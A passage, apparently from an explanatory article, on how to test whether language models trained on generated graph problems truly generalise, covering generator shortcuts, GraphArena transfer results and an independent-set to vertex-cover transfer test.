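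A tester can also keep the graphs the same size and change their type. Generators leave patterns in their graphs that can give away the answer. For example, if a script plants a Hamiltonian cycle and lists the planted edges first, a model can learn to read the cycle off the top of the list. Shuffling the edges, taking graphs from real networks, or using graphs on which a common greedy rule fails would expose such shortcuts.

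New problem types are the hardest test for a model trained on generated problems. The 7B model trained on the GraphWiz tasks solved only 0.2% to 1.2% of GraphArena's small problems. Tang and colleagues attribute the low scores to differences in tasks and graph formats. Changing one at a time would show which matters.

Some pairs of problems are especially useful for this because a single step turns an answer to one into an answer to the other. An independent set is a set of nodes with no edges between them, and the remaining nodes always form a vertex cover. On the five-node graph, B and E form a largest independent set, which leaves A, C and D as a smallest cover. A tester could train a model on independent sets only and then ask it for vertex covers of the same graphs. A model that had learned only to produce independent sets would fail. If the model succeeded much more often than an equally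 large one trained on unrelated mathematics, the training would have taught it something about graphs that it could use on a new problem.
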